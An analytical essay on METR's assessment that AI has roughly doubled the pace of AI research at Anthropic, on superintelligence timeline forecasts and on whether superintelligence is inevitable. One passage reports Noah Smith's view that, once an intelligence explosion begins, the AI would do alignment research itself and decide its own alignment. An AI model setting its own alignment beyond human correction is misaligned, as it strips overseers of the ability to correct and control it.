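New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could also have started the acceleration. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that they don't easily explain why the faster pace has lasted. It guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current extra speed, not 80 per cent of all progress. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate if the contributions add, or about 1.7 times if they multiply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7.

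Only a little of the evidence for the 80 per cent is public. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had sped up their own areas considerably. AI's role could still be smaller, because other things also changed in late 2025 and people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

METR had more evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for the 80 per cent estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said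 the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But it adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

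Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress, which is a reason to be cautious about the company's own figures. But METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### How much faster are the researchers?

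Employees estimate that AI speeds up their own work by much more than a factor of two. Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

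Other figures measure different things. A METR survey published in May 2026 asked technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts the code its engineers add to the company's programs. For the November assessment, METR also looked at informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff.

| What the figure describes | Gain | Basis |
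|---|---|---|
| Value of technical workers' output | 1.4 to 2 times (median) | Workers' own estimates, collected by METR |
| Speed of the same workers | 3 times (median) | Workers' own estimates, collected by METR |
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 times | Company count, reported by Anthropic |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff with the Mythos 5 model | About 6 times | Staff's own estimates, implied by The Indian Express |
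| Productivity of Anthropic staff with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Staff's own estimates, reported by The Indian Express |

METR regards the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

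The amount of code is easier to count, but Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the rise implies for research as a whole. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that his mathematics was checked by Claude but not by another person.

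In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra takes another approach, using three steps to estimate researchers' speed from the company's overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She begins with effective compute. If $s$ is the growth rate of software efficiency and $c$ that of training compute, the total growth rate is

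$$g = s + c$$

To double $g$ while $c$ stays the same, software has to improve at the rate $2s + c$, which is $2 + c/s$ times as fast as before. If software and compute contributed equally before, software progress has to triple, and if software contributed twice as much, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and for AI causing only part of it.

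Cotra's second step accounts for the computing power that experiments need. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, as in the version of Davidson and Houlden's formula that gives each a weight of one half. Labour then has to grow by the square of the required speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.

Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. She estimates that after several months, the necessary gain from AI is perhaps tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

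She notes that her result is close to the 12 times that staff reported. This agreement adds little support, because the polls are poor evidence and her calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. If labour has a weight of 0.8 in the formula instead of 0.5, the second step gives only about 2.4 to 4 times. The calculation does show that doubling a company's overall progress would take much more than doubling its researchers' productivity.

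### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, defines a point at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra gives the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects that capabilities overall are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
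2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it had not reached this point and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any plausible measurement error.

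Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company said in its prospectus for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that in the latest version of the filing, Anthropic declares the threshold crossed, partly because of what it expects from its next models. The first condition is worded so that an expectation is enough to meet it.

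Even if METR's central estimate is right, the first condition may not hold. METR compared current progress with a 19-month average, but the policy refers to the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained. If Anthropic sustained a rate above that average before AI contributed much, progress would now have to be more than twice METR's baseline to meet the condition.

In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research itself. METR's later findings describe such a stage, in which progress has sped up but people still do much of the work.

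### Does the loop sustain itself?

A pace that doubles once and then holds steady is fast but is not an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, the writer Ramez Naam argued that no explosion was imminent. According to a later summary by Noahpinion, the economics blog that published his article, Naam saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated. He also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in AI's ability would speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money.

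METR's findings are strong evidence against Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, at least at Anthropic. Naam could not have seen how the company's unreleased models scored. The public record is less clear. Noahpinion says Epoch AI's public index has risen rapidly and steadily, with no sudden change, but that index leaves out unreleased models.

Naam's point about short tasks is largely compatible with METR's findings. He and the commentator Theo Jaffee both concluded from OpenAI's data that AI could not yet fully automate even the smaller research tasks. Anthropic employees similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. But Naam's point supports his case less than it seems to, because assistance alone may have been enough to double the pace.

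It is harder to judge whether AI research faces diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. METR, by contrast, saw no strong diminishing returns and no shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or training and experiment compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of this question.

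These findings are compatible. Cotra also assumes that ideas are getting harder to find, but still thinks progress could speed up further. In the growth equation, the growing difficulty of finding ideas stops the acceleration only if it outweighs the extra research that better AI supplies. Evidence from one company over one year cannot show which effect is larger in the long run, because it covers too few generations of models. Anthropic's spending on computing power was also rising throughout, so METR did not observe what AI's help would achieve with a fixed amount of computing power.

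Naam's warning about resources therefore still partly applies. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not find that progress could continue without growth in compute. Even at Anthropic's old pace, part of its progress depended on rising spending, and it would lose that part if spending levelled off.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect AI to speed up its own development more. He argues that AI systems have gone from poor to outstanding at mathematics within a few years because they can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research allows the same kind of practice. This is plausible for tasks such as making a program run faster, but less convincing for questions that only a long and expensive training run can answer, since nobody can afford thousands of those runs.

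METR sees a substantial risk that further gains in AI ability will accelerate progress further. It cites signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, and 80,000 Hours adds that METR cannot rule out a much faster pace within six months. The acceleration METR has measured so far fits either a feedback loop that is starting to compound or one that will soon level off.

### What people still decide

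According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. People at Anthropic still decide what to investigate and how to interpret the results. One researcher told METR of "discovering very promising directions entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". In this case, people supplied the ideas and chose among the outcomes, while Claude made it practical to try ideas that nobody would previously have had time for. Anthropic describes programming similarly, saying that engineers direct and review the code instead of typing it.

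Anthropic's automation index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from end to end under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to rate the work, so they are less reliable than an outside count would be. But METR also saw early signs of AI working independently in several parts of the training process, and expects that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

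OpenAI reports a comparable division of labour. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress" towards one.

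People also decide whether a large training run goes ahead, and OpenAI's managers have paused some training over safety concerns. Such decisions take very little of a company's time but determine much of what it builds, so the share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how much people direct. A few researchers could leave nearly all the work to AI and still be in charge if they chose the questions and could tell good results from bad ones. They would have much more influence than researchers who did half the work themselves but approved whatever the system proposed.

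Faster research makes it harder to judge results well. If the staff get through ten times as much work, as Cotra estimates, someone who used to spend a five-day week on one set of results would have half a day for each of ten sets. Staff will probably have to ask AI to do some of the checking, but they would then depend on its judgement to decide which results deserve their attention.

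## How far can forecasts of the transition be trusted?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one company over about two and a half years. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive requires extrapolating much further. The main forecasts for superintelligence, or something close to it, range from 2027 to the second half of this century.

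### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also polls superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

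In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) cites their combined estimate of a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

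Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. One of its questions asks when a "weakly general" AI system will arrive, which according to The Decoder must handle tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, the same system has to solve the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and explore all 24 rooms of a complex video game. In an undated snapshot of Metaculus, the median forecast is September 2027 for that question and November 2030 for a stricter one about a "general" system. Another undated snapshot, of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has October 2027 and July 2032, so the forecast for general AI in particular is unstable.

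The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, issued new forecasts on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report. The forecasts, by Lifland and colleagues, use two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

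| Forecaster | Event | Who answered | Central forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 205 experts | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2,778 AI authors | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Metaculus, undated | Weakly general AI | About 1,800 users of the site | September 2027 | None |
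| Metaculus, undated | General AI | Users of the site | November 2030 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | The authors | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | The authors | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Other forecasters responded to METR's report. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

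Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which gave central dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Because the methods share inputs, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. One method extends Anthropic's automation index, another extends workers' estimates of how much AI helps them, and a third keeps only the runs of the group's computer model that match METR's figure. If the past year at Anthropic was exceptional, most of these methods would be wrong for the same reason.

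### Why the dates differ by decades

Much of the difference comes from the definitions. A superhuman AI researcher could work inside one company without anyone outside knowing. AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, must be on sale, affordable and good at nearly every office job. Most of a large panel must also agree that it exists.

Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks.

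The expert panel's median of 2050 is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing this century that AGI has been achieved, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they won't. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 from one half to about 40 per cent, and the probability doesn't reach one half until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the institute took the two medians separately.

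A median also hides how unsure each forecaster is. Again assuming that AGI comes before 2100, the panel's experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Without that assumption, they still gave about a one in five chance of AGI before 2040, which someone who remembered only "2050" would miss. In early 2025 Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, but the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. When a distribution is this wide, a slight change of opinion can move the median by years.

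Some famous dates are the forecasters' most likely year rather than their median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might reach superintelligence in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario appeared. The most likely year usually comes before the median in such forecasts, because superintelligence could arrive a very long time from now but cannot arrive in the past.

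In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

Definitions and conditions do not fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, while the median expert's answers imply about a 20 per cent chance of something similar before 2040. The panel answered six months before METR's report, but the two groups also seem to disagree about how fast AI is developing.

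### Where AI researchers split

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked into the reasons for such disagreement. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, and four others had previously. Nine were at universities, including five doctoral students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

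Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, takes over parts of research, and eventually runs the whole research cycle. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. But in 16 interviews, researchers also raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven discussed computing power as a possible limit, and five discussed data.

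Company researchers mostly thought gradual improvement would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and most thought having the ideas would be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform a field, which makes it hard to train a system to recognise one.

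Company staff may have better evidence, since they work with unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail. Selection and incentives could also explain the split. Participants said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Academics have the opposite incentive, and one participant said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

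Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that can substantially speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought the answer was more complicated. Secrecy would make forecasting harder, because outsiders would have to extrapolate from older systems. It would also delay any milestone that requires a product to be on sale.

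The interviews show why researchers disagree, but not how many hold each view. The sample was small and not random, and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted participants into some of them. The interviews also took place just before the period in which METR found faster progress.

### From 72 years to under half a year

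Burtsev's model shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster AI research. Its central quantity is

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

- $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research.
- $\chi$ is the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, training and the other steps needed to produce the next system.
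- $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

$\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Burtsev puts AI capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the present research approach. Progress slows as it nears the limit. Without any feedback, the time needed to reach a level $x$ is

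$$T(x) = \frac{x}{r(1-x)}$$

where $r$ is the basic speed of research. He places AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8, and sets $r$ at 1/24 per year so that AGI arrives in 2050, the expert panel's date. ASI then takes 96 years, 72 years longer than AGI. He next adds feedback of different strengths, which takes half a year to have its effect.

| Feedback strength $a$ | Highest $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
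|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev stresses that these are outputs of a model, not predictions. Nobody has measured $a$, and he chose its values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The positions of AGI and ASI are also only illustrative, but the results depend heavily on them. Without feedback, the gap would be 32 years if ASI were at 0.7 instead of 0.8, and 192 years if it were at 0.9.

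The model can't confirm the expert panel's date either, because it takes that date as an input. Burtsev treats 2050 as the date AGI would arrive without AI's help with research, but the experts may already have allowed for that help. If so, the model counts some of it twice.

METR's finding that progress has doubled does not show which row of the table is closest to reality. In Burtsev's model, more money and computing power can speed up research without strengthening the feedback, and $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence.

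### The record of past predictions

The best-known early predictions gave dates that were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good guessed that his ultraintelligent machine would arrive by 1978, and he was also wrong. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but 2023 passed without such intelligence. He also said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, so part of his prediction is still open.

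These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. But they are a few memorable cases, and the forecasters had no long series of measurements of AI ability.

More recently, forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reviewed a tournament it ran in 2022, in which superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Specialists gave 8.6 per cent. One such miss proves little, since a few unlikely outcomes should be expected across the tournament's 172 questions. But it was not the only miss. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours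 for an early version of Mythos.

Forecasters who follow AI research closely also underestimated how much AI would speed it up. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Less than three months before METR's report, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

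Forecasters can also overcorrect. The Decoder reported that Metaculus users had moved their forecast for weakly general AI from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. January 2026 has passed, and their median forecast is now a later date.

*AI 2027* allows a more detailed test because it contains many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI advances from fully automated programming to superintelligence within 2027. At 65 per cent of the pace, this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

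The forecasters were grading their own work, and a critic on Second Thoughts argued that the average made the scenario look more accurate than it was. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had pulled the average up, while AI's help to researchers was only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's figures that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either that contribution grew extremely fast during 2026, or the estimates of it are unreliable, or both.

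The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should revise their views when evidence arrives, but someone relying on the latest date should expect it to change again.

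Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the November forecasts repeat an old mistake by treating test results as measures of real work. He used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that AI completes with 80 per cent success, and got about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on capabilities indexes and METR's tests were 41 and 33 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

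A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, so exponential growth could close it in a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam replies that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems can handle grew much more slowly than that between June and October. His data are a serious problem for predictions of full automation that extrapolate from test scores. They conflict less with METR's measurement, which does not require AI to do long tasks on its own.

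80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts. All five had shortened their estimates in recent years, but none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. It concludes that the forecasts neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

A prediction about superintelligence, unlike a prediction of an eclipse, can change whether and when the event happens. Companies and governments that believe superintelligence is two years away may spend more to get there first, which would bring the date forward, or they may take fright and stop. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings that follow from roughly the same premises, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow down.

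The problem is greatest when companies make predictions about their own products. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precise enough to test, and judges it unlikely to come true. Such a prediction partly states what the company intends to do, and it can attract the money and staff that make success more likely.

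Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same article they call for a pause. If they persuade the companies to pause, the system will probably not arrive in 2027, but that would not show that their forecast was wrong, because nobody would know what would have happened without the pause.

A forecast of the form "by year $X$ if progress is as fast as feasible" is therefore not the chance that the event will happen by then. To get that, a reader has to include the possibility of a slowdown:

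$$P(X) = (1-s)\,P(X \mid \text{no slowdown}) + s\,P(X \mid \text{slowdown})$$

Here $P(X)$ is the chance that the event happens by year $X$, and $s$ is the chance of a slowdown before then. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance by 2027 without a slowdown and 5 per cent with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 40 per cent, the overall chance is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5, or 32 per cent. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give forecasts of 50 and 32 per cent because only one of them allows for a slowdown.

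The expert panel's question did not tell experts to assume that nobody would slow AI development, so some may have allowed for regulation or a public backlash. This may explain part of the difference between the panel's forecasts and those of Lifland and colleagues.

The condition also has to be clear enough to check. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and people could disagree about whether that pause was "substantial". Even if everyone goes as fast as they can, the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come after the median date as before it, so the median is neither the earliest possible date nor a deadline.

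Governments might also want forecasts of what a slowdown would achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that an ordinary conditional forecast may not show this. Suppose governments are most likely to order a pause after a serious accident. Forecasters might correctly expect more harm in futures with a pause than in futures without one, even if every pause reduced the harm. To judge the policy, a government needs to compare what would happen with and without a pause in the same circumstances.

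The right forecast to use depends on the decision. Someone choosing a career needs a forecast that includes the chance that people will slow AI down. A government deciding whether to slow it down needs one that assumes no slowdown, because a forecast that already includes the chance of someone acting could make action seem less necessary. Mowshowitz's advice applies to both. He considers a plan inadequate if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer.

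## Is the arrival of superintelligence inevitable?

Forecasts that assume no slowdown leave open whether people could slow AI down if they wanted to. Several writers think that superintelligence will come whatever people decide, provided it is possible at all. People who call it inevitable often run three claims together:

- *Existence:* someone will build it at some time.
- *Timing:* someone will build it soon.
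- *Form:* its design and use are already settled.

A person can accept the first claim and reject the others. Once people understood electricity, someone was probably bound to build power stations, but countries still chose different voltages and plugs.

### Four arguments for inevitability

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argues that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that laws or customs against such advances merely ensure "that someone else will get them first". His argument works best against a ban in one country. If everyone kept a ban, there would be no "someone else", so Vinge also has to assume that somebody would break it. His only reason for assuming this is how tempting the advantage would be.

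Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes the more cautious *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research priorities affect which capabilities come sooner. But if people neglect the direct route to a capability, they may reach it indirectly, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. If the conjecture is right and superintelligence is possible, banning AI research alone would not prevent it, because the rest of science would continue and make the forbidden step easier over time.

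Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might never develop the technology it requires, even though science continued. A permanent, effective ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. The conjecture assumes that no such ban will last, so it cannot be used to prove that none will. It also gives no date for when a capability will be obtained, and Bostrom adds that people who obtain one need not use it in any particular way, or at all.

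Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a much stronger claim. *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but can't stop from reaching the valley floor. They point out that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and cities with street grids, although they had developed separately for over 10,000 years. They conclude that technologies appear soon after they become possible. By their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

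In 1886, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently invented the same process for smelting aluminium. Simultaneous inventions like this are good evidence that one inventor's refusal to develop a technology rarely matters. They are weaker evidence about a whole society's refusal, since neither man was defying a ban.

The economist Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen. He thinks people could slow it if they were frightened enough, but not stop it. He doubts the extra time would help alignment research, because once an explosion began, the AI would do that research itself and decide its own alignment. He also thinks that even without an explosion, steady progress at the present rate would make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years.

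| Argument | Existence | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Inevitable if possible | Expected by 2030 | Open: people can set the initial conditions |
| Bostrom | Inevitable if development continues and the conjecture is true | No claim | Open |
| Barnett and colleagues, on full automation | Inevitable | People may be able to delay it | Largely fixed: AI will replace workers instead of assisting them |
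| Smith, on an intelligence explosion | Inevitable if possible | People could delay it by a few years | People can probably do little to affect it |

All four papers accept, with conditions, that superintelligence will exist, but only two argue that people have little influence over the form it takes. *Human agency at stake* also accepts that automation is inevitable, but denies that this inevitability is what limits human agency.

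### How much time a slowdown would buy

Smith supports his view with some simple arithmetic. If people halved the pace of AI progress, he says, an explosion due in 2028 would come in 2030, and one due in 2032 would come in 2037. Suppose that $T$ years of work remain at the present pace and people reduce the pace to a fraction $f$ of what it was. The work then takes $T/f$ years, and the delay is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{f} - 1\right)$$

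Halving the pace would cause a delay equal to the time that was left. Smith's rough dates leave about two years in one case and five in the other. Larger reductions would cause much longer delays.

| Pace | Delay if 2 years remain | Delay if 5 years remain |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 years | 5 years |
| One quarter | 6 years | 15 years |
| One tenth | 18 years | 45 years |

So Smith gets a delay of only a few years partly because he chose to halve the pace. The delay also depends on when the slowdown starts. If only six months remain, halving the pace adds just six more. Smith is right that only a complete halt would prevent the explosion for good, if progress is otherwise certain to reach it. But a delay of 18 or 45 years would be long enough for governments to change their minds several times, in either direction. It would also be much harder to maintain than a short one.

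Smith's doubt about alignment research depends on the assumption that people lose control of the pace once the intelligence explosion begins. If they could still hold research to a tenth of its natural speed, a six-month transition would take five years. It is not obvious that they could, because the reward for breaking the limit would be greatest then.

### Competition as a filter

In a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could push technology along a fixed path even if nobody wanted to go there. He calls it military–economic adaptationism. It works roughly as follows:

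1. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt.
2. Some technologies make the societies that adopt them richer or stronger in war.
3. Those societies conquer or outgrow the others, unless the others copy them.
4. Eventually nearly every surviving society has the technology, whatever its people originally preferred.

Dafoe argues that this kind of determinism and the opposing view, that societies shape their own technology, can both be right, but at different scales. Individuals' choices may explain much of what happens in one country over ten years, but less of what happens among many rival states over centuries.

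A useful technology can go unused for a very long time. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although handcarts would have been useful even without draught animals. He adds that the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. *No True Scotland* uses other surprising cases from premodern societies to argue that technology has more viable paths than people tend to assume. But Spanish conquerors eventually brought wheeled transport to Mexico, much as Dafoe's mechanism would predict.

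The mechanism may apply less well to superintelligence. It works only if there is time for some societies to fall behind, and a fast transition could end before any do. Leaders might still build superintelligence because they expected to fall behind without it, but the outcome would then depend on their beliefs about their rivals, which can change. The mechanism also favours only technologies that benefit their adopters, and a state that built a machine it couldn't control might gain nothing from being first.

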